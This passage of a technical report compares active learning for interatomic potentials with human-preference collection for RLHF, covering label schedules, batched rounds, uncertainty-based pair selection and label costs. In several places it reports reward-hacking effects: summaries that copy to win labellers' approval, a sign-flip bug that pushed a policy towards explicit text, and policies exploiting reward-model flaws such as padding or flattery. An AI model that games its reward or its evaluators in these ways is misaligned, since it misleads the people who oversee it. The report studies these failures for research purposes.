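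The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used three reward models to predict the winner of each pair, and sent the contractor the pairs on which the predictions differed most. DP-GEN picks arrangements of atoms in much the same way. In some tasks, the program's selection rule did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The program requested labels most often at the start. For each Atari game, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of random play before training, to reduce the risk that the policy would learn something bad from an untrained reward model and never recover. The request rate then fell, reaching about half by the time training had run twice as long. This schedule gave the reward model a good start and still let it adapt to new behaviour.

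Contractors kept only roughly to the schedule because they worked at an uneven pace. The researchers also ran each game with automatic labels, generated instantly from the game's true score. On most games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 5,500 automatic ones or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer automatic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game. Their experiment doesn't separate the three, so it doesn't show how much the uneven timing hurt performance.

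The experiments needed only 30 minutes to 5 hours of human labelling, while training on an Atari game took about a day. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, with the researchers as the labellers. People can evidently provide labels quickly when the clips are short and the labellers are already at their screens and don't need vetting.

To test whether labels had to arrive during training, the team collected every comparison at the beginning and then trained the policy as before. Performance was poor. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and rallies repeated the same sequence of moves endlessly. The reward model had learned only the part of the true reward that was visible in early play. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, and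 there were no new labels to correct the reward model's scores.

### Sixty thousand labels for two million episodes

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers working through the company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs for each prompt.

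An episode was one output that the policy wrote and the reward model scored. A formula fixed how many labels the researchers required before episode n:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/M)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels before training starts, N is the final number, and M is the number of episodes, which was two million. If N₀ is 15,000 and N is 60,000, the run needs about 34,700 labels by a quarter of the way through, 48,750 by the halfway point and 57,200 by three quarters. Like the Atari schedule, the formula requires most of the labels early.

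Training paused if fewer than the required l(n) labels had arrived. To make pauses less likely, the program kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for the labellers. In the example, the requirement rises by 1,000 labels about every 22,000 episodes at the start of the run. An answer could therefore arrive about 22,000 episodes after the policy wrote the output without delaying training, but it would apply to output from a slightly older policy.

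The program trained the reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time after the same number of new labels. Each retraining started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The policy therefore trained against 20 fixed reward models in turn, each for 100,000 episodes on average, even though labels arrived continuously. People provided at most 60,000 labels over two million episodes, or about one for every 33 outputs that the reward model scored.

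### Did the fresh labels help?

Ziegler and colleagues compared online collection with an offline version, in which labellers judged only outputs from the original language model. For each comparison they drew 1,024 articles or posts, and a summary won if at least two of three labellers preferred it. The percentages below show how often the online model trained with 60,000 labels won.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
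|---|---|---|
| Offline model, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| Online model, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Online model, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 60% lost, 40% won |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |

The online model beat the offline one on both kinds of text. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, which doesn't match its table of results.) With 1,024 texts, the random choice of texts would shift these percentages by only a point or two. Random variation between training runs is a bigger problem, because two runs with identical settings can produce policies of different quality, and each row compares only one run of each model.

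The second row suggests how large this effect could be. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels lost to the model with half as many, 40 to 60. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so the likely explanation is luck in one of the runs, yet the gap is not much smaller than the one between online and offline collection. Online collection also raised the average score on news articles by three points on ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written one. Ziegler and colleagues caution that this gain may be largely noise, because repeating runs with human labellers was expensive.

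On the style tasks, online collection brought no clear gain. With 5,000 labels, the online model tied with the offline one on positive tone and won 52 to 48 on description. Raising the number of labels to 20,000 made little difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need very little data, in which case labels on the original model's outputs would be enough.

The team also did not test whether slower, better-checked labels would have closed the gap. It had expected online collection to be essential, so it required the same fast answers from labellers in the offline experiments.

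### Summaries that copied

The summarisation models had learned to copy. With 60,000 labels, the online model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. It copied selectively, often skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

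The instructions partly explain this, because they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copying was an easy way to avoid false statements, since a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with six of each for the original language model.

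Labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and accuracy only partly explains why. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers favoured copying as a shortcut, because they could find a sentence in the source within seconds but needed much longer to check a paraphrase. If so, fresh labels could not have fixed the problem. The labellers saw the policy's latest outputs throughout the run, and their choices kept teaching the reward model to favour copying.

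### Checking labellers at the speed of training

The researchers blame online collection for their failure to notice this in time. Scale AI had adapted its usual quality control to suit subjective tasks and fast answers. A few trusted labellers first answered questions about outputs from the original language model. Scale AI then mixed the questions they agreed on into the ordinary work as checks, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

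Identifying a bad labeller takes time, because the labeller has to answer a number of check questions before a pattern emerges. By then, the program might already have trained the reward model on some of that labeller's answers. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after.

The check questions also became recognisable as the policy changed. At first they looked exactly like the real ones, since both came from the original model, but the policy's outputs gradually began to look different. An observant labeller could then have saved careful work for the checks. Even an honest labeller's score on the checks became less informative, because it measured skill at judging outputs that the policy no longer produced. In an earlier version of the system, labellers rated outputs from 1 to 10 and adjusted their scale as the outputs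 changed, so a 7 late in the run did not mean the same as a 7 at the start.

Online collection also caused technical problems. It combined data gathering, reward-model training and policy training in one distributed system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Each component was hard to investigate while the others kept changing, so the team often had to switch to offline training to find a fault and then switch back.

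One bug showed how little control the labellers had. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original language model. With both reversed, the text stayed fluent, but training now favoured the outputs that people liked least. Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run, just as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line.

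### Why they chose batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batched collection was the best compromise, and planned to use it. In this method, a developer collects labels on the current policy's outputs, trains a reward model on them, and freezes the reward model while the policy trains. Then the developer samples outputs from the new policy and starts again. The training program doesn't sit idle when labels take days to arrive, so there is time to remove bad labellers before the reward model trains on their answers. Engineers can also rerun one stage without rerunning the others.

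The drawback of collecting labels in batches is that the policy trains for a whole round against a fixed reward model, so it has longer to find and exploit the model's errors. How much this matters depends on how much the policy changes in a round. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work by Jiwei Li and co-workers, who found in simulation that online and batched training performed similarly on a simple dialogue task.

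Larger models have given researchers another reason to collect preferences in batches. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) contrasts updating the policy after every comparison with collecting a large batch before each update, and adopts batches because updating a large language model takes a lot of computation. Researchers who fit potentials often work in rounds too, but their labels come from DFT, so they don't need the time between rounds to check whether human labelers are paying attention.

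It is less clear how long a round should be. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson and colleagues (2022) ran two rounds, starting with 55,000 recorded episodes, with an agent that built towers of objects on request. They left open how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

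Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. They call this "iterated online" training, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also uses "online" for such repeated rounds. This is batched collection in this report's terms, because the team trained new models for each round before giving them to the workers. The rounds produced 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness, or about 4,400 a week.

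Training against a reward model tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, and labels on near-identical answers are of little use for training the next reward model. To keep the comparisons varied, the team had workers talk to several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

The team also kept quality control from slowing the weekly cycle. It judged the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and continued with a selected group. Reading a few conversations is much faster than measuring the accuracy of someone's choices, but it is a less direct test. The researchers later found that the workers' choices agreed only modestly with their own.

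To test the value of newer data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings and number of comparisons, about 44,000. They trained the first only on comparisons from conversations with the initial model, and the second on equal parts from the initial model, the models that picked the best of several answers, and the weekly policies. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

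The experiment rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of weekly updates. Only a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds, and another third came from models that were better than the initial one for a different reason. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the workers had probably improved too, so the later labels may have been better regardless of which model produced the answers.

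Later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model picked the workers' choice in 74% of test comparisons from the initial model, but in only 67% of those from the weekly policies. As a policy improves, both of its answers tend to be good, and the difference between them gets smaller.

Meta worked on a much larger scale. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches, by Lambert's count, with an average of about 100,000 per batch. They used these to train five successive versions of the chatbot with RLHF, so there were roughly three batches of labels for each version. The team trained its early reward models on public preference data while the first batches were still coming in.

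Touvron and colleagues thought it important to label the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's outputs change. They also set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test the reward model's accuracy on both recent and older outputs.

The rounds also caused some forgetting, as fine-tuning a potential can. The team trained the chatbot's third version only on answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved this.

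### Collection in 2025 and 2026

Preference labels are still collected weekly. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of deliveries. The early weeks go largely to calibration, and developers can expect to discard more of those labels because of poor quality. They hope the policy will improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, people still keep comparing answers from a model its developers don't trust until the contract ends.

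Lambert uses "on-policy" loosely for such preference data, to mean that the outputs come from the current family of models, not necessarily the latest version. Weekly deliveries are workable because outputs from slightly older versions are acceptable. This flexibility would help little in a molecular simulation, which needs the correct forces for its current arrangement of atoms before it can safely take another step.

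The largest developers publish little about their current schedules. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and says the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. The six-week contract therefore illustrates common practice but isn't evidence of how any particular leading model was made.

Cycles can be much faster when a product's own users supply the labels. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours, which Cursor considered fast for the industry. In March 2026, Cursor reported a new version every five hours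 for Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks under a user's direction.

These cycles are short because the feedback comes from people's ordinary work, so the company doesn't have to recruit anyone, send out questions or wait for labels. This feedback carries less information than a preference label, since a programmer who accepts a suggestion has usually seen no alternative, and may reject a good one because it came at the wrong moment. But at Tab's volume, a two-hour cycle covers some 33 million requests, so the company can average out much of that noise. A developer without such traffic still has to hire labellers and wait for their labels.

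## How each loop decides what to have labelled

DFT calculations and human judgements are most useful for cases that the learned model gets wrong. The model's error on a case is unknown until the case is labelled, so the acquisition criterion uses a substitute, usually an estimate of the model's uncertainty. This works only if the estimate rises with the true error and the candidates include cases with large errors.

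### Uncertainty and error in potentials

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it matches the errors that occur. For example, the true value should fall inside a calibrated model's 90% range about nine times in ten. Choosing cases for DFT doesn't require calibration, because the estimate only has to rank the worst predictions among the most uncertain.

Chepkasov and colleagues cite several recent comparisons in which disagreement within a committee of potentials correlated only weakly and unreliably with the true error. They conclude that no method of estimating uncertainty is best for all models and applications, and that calibration on the unlabelled arrangements from which the loop selects remains largely unsolved.

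A committee's members usually share a design and much of their training data, so they can make the same mistake. Measuring their disagreement doesn't reveal such a mistake.

Potentials from different developers are less likely to share mistakes. In *MLIP Detective*, Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose physical tests for the foundation potential MACE-MPA-0, and compared the potential's results with those of three others. One test lifted a carbon monoxide molecule off a copper surface. In a standard benchmark, MACE-MPA-0 had come within 0.04 eV of the experimental value for this pair, its best result, but the benchmark only checks the energy of the molecule at rest on the surface. As the molecule left, MACE-MPA-0 predicted an energy barrier of 0.208 eV, while DFT gave 0.022 eV along the same path. All else being equal, that error would make the molecule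 leave about a thousand times less often than it should at room temperature. The other three potentials predicted no barrier, so the comparison revealed the error before anyone ran DFT.

In a second case, the program found that MACE-MPA-0 predicted energies that were far too high for oxygen or fluorine on certain metals. The likely cause was training data that mixed two kinds of DFT calculation. Another potential, SevenNet-Omni, has separate outputs for different training sets. Switching it to the output for the mixed data raised its energies for the affected combinations by 4.8 eV on average and hardly changed the others. The models in a committee trained entirely on the mixed data would probably have predicted similar wrong energies.

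### When random sampling does better

Selecting structures only for high uncertainty can fill the training set with extreme or distorted ones that have little bearing on the property of interest. Chepkasov and colleagues report at least one case in which random sampling produced a better potential for this reason.

They also describe "active-learning bias", in which the selected arrangements are not a fair sample of those in the intended application, so standard validation can make a potential look more general than it is. A reported saving in DFT calculations therefore holds for the task and selection method that the researchers tested, and the same training set may not suit another task.

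Researchers can avoid this bias by testing a potential on arrangements drawn at random from a DFT simulation of the material. But a random sample from a short simulation is unlikely to contain rare events.

### Missing and false minima

Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, showed that such a test can miss serious errors. They trained potentials for 112 solids on randomly chosen steps from DFT simulations and tested them on other steps. Every potential passed, with average errors below 1 millielectronvolt per atom for energies and 0.01 eV/Å for forces. Yet for ten of the materials, about 9%, the potential was badly wrong about atomic arrangements that simulations rarely reach and the training data did not include.

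At 300 K, atoms in copper iodide (CuI) occasionally leave their places and form a defect, which disturbs the vibrations that carry heat. Earlier work had found that these defects lower the material's thermal conductivity by a factor of 3.5. In the DFT simulations, they appeared only after more than 35 picoseconds, if at all. Kang and colleagues trained their first potential on a run without a defect, as researchers might do with an unfamiliar material. The potential had no energy minimum where the defect should be, and it produced no defects in 30 simulations of one nanosecond each.

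The learned potential for silver gallium selenide (AgGaSe₂) had the opposite problem, a false minimum. A defect formed after 480 picoseconds of simulation with this potential, but DFT has no minimum there and gives the defect a very unfavourable energy. Adding more training data from the original DFT simulation did not help, because that simulation never went near the false minimum.

To correct such errors, the team ran simulations on the current potentials and sent 30 new arrangements to DFT in each round. It estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among six potentials. The chance of selecting an arrangement was the product of two factors:

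P(select) = P(uncertainty) × P(energy)

The first factor is one half when the uncertainty is two standard deviations above its average on test arrangements, and it soon approaches 1 beyond that. The second is 1 up to one standard deviation above the average energy, then falls exponentially, reaching 0.2 at 1.8 standard deviations. An arrangement with very high uncertainty and an energy 1.8 standard deviations above average therefore has about a one in five chance of selection. The energy factor keeps out structures that would never occur. Because the potentials themselves predict the energies, a real structure's predicted energy may be too high, and the gradual fall still gives it some chance of being labelled with DFT.

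For copper iodide, the potential matched DFT along the path to the defect by the fifth round, although Chepkasov and colleagues had given the program no information about the defect. They report that the potentials for both materials behaved correctly after roughly 300 to 330 additional DFT calculations.

The silver gallium selenide result depended on where the exploratory simulations happened to go. Kang and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty, based on the energy, the largest force, and how far the forces depart from those of simple springs. In the run that used the largest force, some simulations entered the false minimum. The program sent arrangements from there to DFT, and the error disappeared. No simulation entered the minimum in the other two runs, so the error remained. Since entering it is largely a matter of chance, this doesn't establish that the measure based on the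 largest force is better than the other two.

The test error was misleading here. It jumped when the program corrected the false minimum, because the potential then also had to fit a distant region with few data points. The test errors of the uncorrected potentials improved smoothly. A researcher choosing among the three potentials by test error would have rejected the only one without the false minimum.

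### Steering simulations towards uncertainty

An acquisition criterion can only select from arrangements that the simulation has generated. Zou, Birks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials* that ordinary simulations tend to stay trapped in one energy basin. The candidates are then similar, whatever criterion researchers use to choose among them.

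Maksim Kulichenko and co-workers dealt with this through uncertainty-driven dynamics, which adds an artificial energy term to the simulation. The term is calculated from the committee's disagreement and pushes the atoms towards arrangements on which the potentials disagree. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test on acetylacetone, a small molecule in which a proton can hop from one oxygen atom to another. At 350 K, half a nanosecond of biased simulation produced 90 proton transfers, while an unbiased simulation at the same temperature produced none. Heating is the traditional way to speed up rare events, but an unbiased simulation at 620 K produced only 48 transfers.

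A biased simulation no longer visits arrangements at the frequencies set by their energies, so it may collect structures with little physical relevance. Zou and colleagues propose a compromise that uses several copies of the system. One force draws each copy towards low energies, and another pushes it away from similar copies. In an idealised limit with infinitely many copies, the ordinary thermal distribution remains a stable outcome. In their tests, which included a small peptide and a silicon surface, the method reached higher accuracy in fewer training rounds than the alternatives.

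Steering by disagreement does not target errors that every potential in the committee shares. Where the potentials make the same error, they agree, so the artificial energy term is close to zero and does not push the atoms towards those configurations.

### Uncertainty in a reward model

Calibration is harder to check for a reward model than for an interatomic potential. One DFT calculation gives the potential's exact fitting error for the arrangement of atoms calculated. But if a reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of being preferred to answer B and a person picks B, the model may still be right. Distinguishing a 70% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 25 independent judgements of the same pair.

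A reward model also has two kinds of uncertainty. People may be divided over two answers, or the model may have too little data to predict which one they prefer. New labels mainly reduce the second kind, called epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble, the counterpart of a committee of potentials, separates the two. If four reward models each give A a 50% chance of beating B, their agreement suggests that people are divided, and another label would improve the models little. If they give 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree because they have too little data.

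Training many full-sized reward models would require a lot of computation. An epistemic neural network gets a similar effect from a single network with an extra input, z, which selects one of many versions of its prediction. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 100 versions. A shared language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, from which a main output stage computes a reward. Each version adds to this reward the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random parameters and one trained on the labels. With plenty of data, the trained network can compensate for the random one, so the versions converge, but their random differences remain where data are scarce. These additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

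The program then samples 16 answers to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs, and requests a label for the pair with the largest variance:

Var over z of P(A preferred to B | z)

In one example, the task was to judge whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them gives almost no information. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

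### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this rule in a March 2026 test of active selection for language models. The policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not yet put through RLHF. The team had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and compared four algorithms.

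| Algorithm | Policy that writes the answers | When the models change | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | After all labels have arrived | Random |
| Periodic | The policy from the last round | Every 25,600 choices, with training restarted from the initial models | Random |
| Online | The current policy | Every 64 choices | Random pair from 16 answers |
| Information-directed | The current policy | Every 64 choices | Pair with the largest variance among 16 answers |

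Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate helped, but the final policy was still worse than the team's method could achieve.

Asghari and colleagues' fix changes the signal that determines how strongly training favours an answer. Normally this signal is the predicted probability that the answer beats its rival, minus one half. If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, the signal is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. They add a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge". With a constant of 0.05, for example, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so training reinforces A a little more and suppresses B a little less. They support the nudge with experiments, in which training no longer collapsed, even at the full learning rate. They also penalise the policy for drifting from a moving average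 of its recent parameters instead of from the fixed starting model.

The team measured each policy by its win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched what the offline algorithm achieved with 200,000. This more than tenfold gain reflects both constant updating and selecting informative pairs. The offline algorithm used labels only for the starting policy's answers, whereas developers such as Anthropic and Meta already label answers from newer policies.

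The headline 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate and extended both curves far beyond the data, projecting that one million choices with their method would match one billion with the offline method. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection depends on the offline curve holding over a 5,000-fold increase in labels.

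A simulator made all the choices in place of people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored both answers. The program used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores into each answer's probability of winning, then drew the winner at random with those probabilities. The team chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complex, as people's are. But the policy's own reward model also assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, and real people's choices may not fit it as closely.

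The same Gemini-based model computed the final win rates. If the policy learned to exploit a flaw in that model, the policy's win rate would rise whether or not people liked the result. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently a policy can learn the preferences of one fixed model.

That model answered immediately and always applied the same standards, so the experiment could not show what happens when labels arrive late, when labellers lose concentration, or when a policy learns to persuade them. The delay alone would be a serious obstacle. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices require just over 300 updates, and each must wait for its labels. If collecting and checking a batch took one day, the run would take about ten months.

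### Smaller experiments and a warning from theory

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimated uncertainty only in the last layer of a small reward model, built on a language model with 70 million parameters. Another reward model labelled the comparisons in place of people. With 1,400 comparisons, their best setting predicted the preferred answer in 59.7% of test cases, compared with 56.1% when pairs were chosen at random and 50% for guessing. The advantage over random pairs is modest, since both results are averages over three runs and those for random pairs varied by about two percentage points between runs.

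Cercola and colleagues' method can favour pairs with high uncertainty, pairs of strong answers, or a mix of the two. With 1,400 comparisons, the choice made little difference. With 3,500, favouring strong answers scored best, at 63.5%, compared with 58.7% for favouring uncertainty. They suggest that exploring uncertain pairs becomes less useful once the model has enough data. But this was a single run, and random selection scored lower with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, so chance may have played a large part.

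Reward models can also use D-optimality, the criterion behind the extrapolation grade. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is linear in a set of features. A comparison then carries information only about x, the difference between the features of the two outputs. Their algorithm looks for the pair that most increases the determinant of V, a matrix that accumulates these differences:

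det(V + xxᵀ)

Suppose the two features are length and correctness, V starts as the identity matrix, and people have judged nine pairs that differ by one unit in length and not at all in correctness. Another such pair would raise the determinant of V by 10%, while a pair that differs by one unit only in correctness would double it, so the algorithm picks the second. It collects many candidate pairs before requesting labels, so several people can label pairs in parallel. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm only on balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences computed from the task's true reward. It performed at least as well as versions without D-optimal selection and needed considerably fewer labels.

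An algorithm can correctly identify where its estimates are uncertain and still request a comparison that doesn't reduce that uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses "optimistic" methods, which score uncertain answers generously. In its example, there is one good answer and two equally poor ones. If the first comparison is between the poor answers, it remains uncertain how either compares with the good one, so the algorithm favours both. It then draws both answers for the next comparison from the same policy and usually compares the poor ones again, which provides no information about the good one.

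Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, one such algorithm stays well short of the best policy for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. To fix this, they take one answer from the current policy and the other from the previous one. The paper is purely theoretical, and its guarantees cover a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

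### Confidently overrated outputs

Choosing the pair with the largest variance works well when the reward model's prediction of the winner is uncertain, but badly when that prediction is confident and wrong. Asghari and colleagues explain that if the model gives one answer a very high probability of winning, the comparison's expected information is low, and so is the pair's ranking.

The Bradley–Terry formula strengthens this effect. Suppose two versions of a reward model score a padded answer and a concise one, and their estimates of the padded answer's lead differ by two points. If the estimates are −1 and +1, the predicted chances that the padded answer wins are 27% and 73%. If they are 3 and 5, the chances are 95% and 99%. The gap in reward is the same, but the variance of the predicted choice is about 130 times smaller in the second case, so the program will probably pick a different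 pair to have labelled, even if everyone would have preferred the concise answer.

Selecting pairs at random avoids this blind spot because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The version of D-optimality that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use doesn't depend on it either, but that method helps only if the features capture what is wrong with the answer. With either method, the policy still has to produce a better answer for comparison. If the policy now pads every answer, people can only choose between padded answers.

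Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for a different warning sign. They request labels where the reward model disagrees with the base policy, the language model before RLHF. For several sampled answers to a prompt, the program computes

conflict = |(r − mean r)/(spread of r) − (log π₀ − mean log π₀)/(spread of log π₀)|

where r is an answer's reward, π₀ is its probability under the base policy, and the spreads are standard deviations. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is one below, the conflict is 2.5. The program selects prompts whose answers show high conflict on average and whose rankings by reward and by probability differ. The reward model's own confidence plays no part in the calculation.

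In one case, a prompt asked how to conceal the disposal of toxic chemicals. Neither the base policy nor the reward model had learned about environmental harm in its safety training. The base policy assigned a low probability to an answer with detailed advice, but the reward model scored it highly, as if it were safe. Labelling this answer would correct a harmful error that could have been missed because the reward model was confident.

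Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness. The table compares it with choosing the same number of labels at random, using the strictest conflict threshold in each task.

| Labels added | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Selected by conflict | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Reward models supplied the labels for these results and also scored the policies. The advantage over random selection remained when GPT-4o supplied the labels instead, but no human labellers took part.

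Liu and colleagues saw results improve at stricter thresholds, which send fewer cases for labelling. They also credit this improvement to conflict selection, but random selection improved too when they reduced its number of labels to match, so something other than the choice of cases must explain part of the trend.

The conflict score could help catch padded answers. Each added word lowers an answer's total probability under the base policy, so a long answer with a high reward tends to get a high conflict score. The score is less useful against flattery if the base policy already flatters users often. When the reward model also overrates flattering answers, the score stays low and the program doesn't request a label.

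## What one label costs and how much it tells

A good acquisition criterion reduces the number of labels a model needs, but the total cost also depends on what each label costs and how much the model learns from it. Neither DFT nor human judgement is reliably cheaper per label, because a quick human choice costs less than a large DFT calculation, while an expert's comparison costs more than a small DFT calculation.

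### The price of a DFT calculation

A standard DFT program describes electrons with waves called orbitals and must keep each one mathematically independent of the others. Doubling the size of a system doubles the number of orbitals, which quadruples the number of pairs to check. Each orbital also extends over twice the volume, so each check takes twice as long and the total work increases eightfold. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, call this roughly cubic growth with the number of electrons a major limitation of DFT. For the same number of atoms, elements with more outer electrons also take longer to compute.

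The time also depends on the chosen precision. Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Application-specific Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, timed calculations on beryllium cells averaging 50 atoms, using one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. They compared six precision levels, which differed in how much detail the orbitals could have and how finely the program sampled them across the repeating crystal. An average calculation took 8 seconds at the lowest level, 92 seconds at the fifth and 996 seconds at the highest. The highest level took about eleven times as long as the fifth, but the results were within one millielectronvolt per atom of each other, a common accuracy target for potentials. Small training sets computed at lower precision could produce a potential nearly as good as the best, provided that the fit weighted energies and forces suitably.

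Other calculations take hours. *ML-COHP* (2026) reports 2 to 14 hours for cells of 48 to 105 atoms containing grain boundaries in a boride ceramic. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Phonon and Thermal Properties* (2026), the DFT calculations for ten large training structures took an average of 18.8 hours per material. If they ran on the same 144 processor cores as the study's other DFT calculations, each structure took about 270 core-hours (one core-hour is one core running for one hour). Fitting the potential afterwards took one to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

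Large datasets give an average computing time per calculation, taken over many kinds of calculation. OMol25 contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on molecular systems of up to 350 atoms. According to slides from Berkeley Lab, which took part in the project, 100 million calculations took over six billion core-hours, or about 60 core-hours each. The slides also list three earlier datasets that took about 400 million core-hours each, or roughly 2 per calculation for catalysts, 4 for inorganic materials and 14 for metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals).

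The dollar costs below assume 3 cents per core-hour and $2 per hour for an A100. They would change in proportion to real rates, which vary between university clusters and commercial clouds. A beryllium calculation costs 5 cents at the fifth precision level and 55 cents at the highest. An average OMol25 calculation costs $1.80, and one of the 270-core-hour structures costs about $8.

Meng and colleagues' small-cell method reduced the processor time for DFT by a factor of up to 237 compared with training only on 54-atom cells. Some complete potentials for potassium took fewer than 120 core-hours, or less than $4 at the assumed rate. Cells with fewer atoms need finer sampling of the orbitals, which offsets part of the saving. The team used 512 sampling points for a two-atom cell, compared with 27 for a 54-atom cell.

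### The price of a comparison

A simple judgement takes about a minute. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items in each of two datasets and averaged 56 to 57 seconds per item, not counting long pauses.

Crowd workers can provide such judgements for a few cents. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1.45 for 20 two-way choices that required no expertise, or about 7 cents per choice. The survey took 26 minutes on average instead of the expected ten, so workers earned only $3.33 an hour. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, the same work would have cost 16 cents per choice.

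Preference labels for reward models tend to cost more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a labelling time of 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair and an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. Lambert puts the price in 2026 at around $1 or more per preference label, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A minute's work at $20 an hour costs 33 cents in wages, so a price of several dollars must reflect longer tasks, scarcer skills, or the labelling company's expenses and profit.

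For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), researchers paid participants about €15 an hour to compare pieces of code and explain their choices. They estimated a rate of six pairs an hour, or ten minutes and about €2.50 per pair. Published timings for specialists such as doctors and mathematicians are scarce. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check two answers, each comparison costs $25.

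The table arranges these examples roughly by cost, using the assumed computing prices for DFT.

| Label | Time or computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DFT on about 50 beryllium atoms, fifth precision level | 92 seconds on one A100 | 5 cents |
| Crowd worker's two-way choice | 78 seconds | 7 cents |
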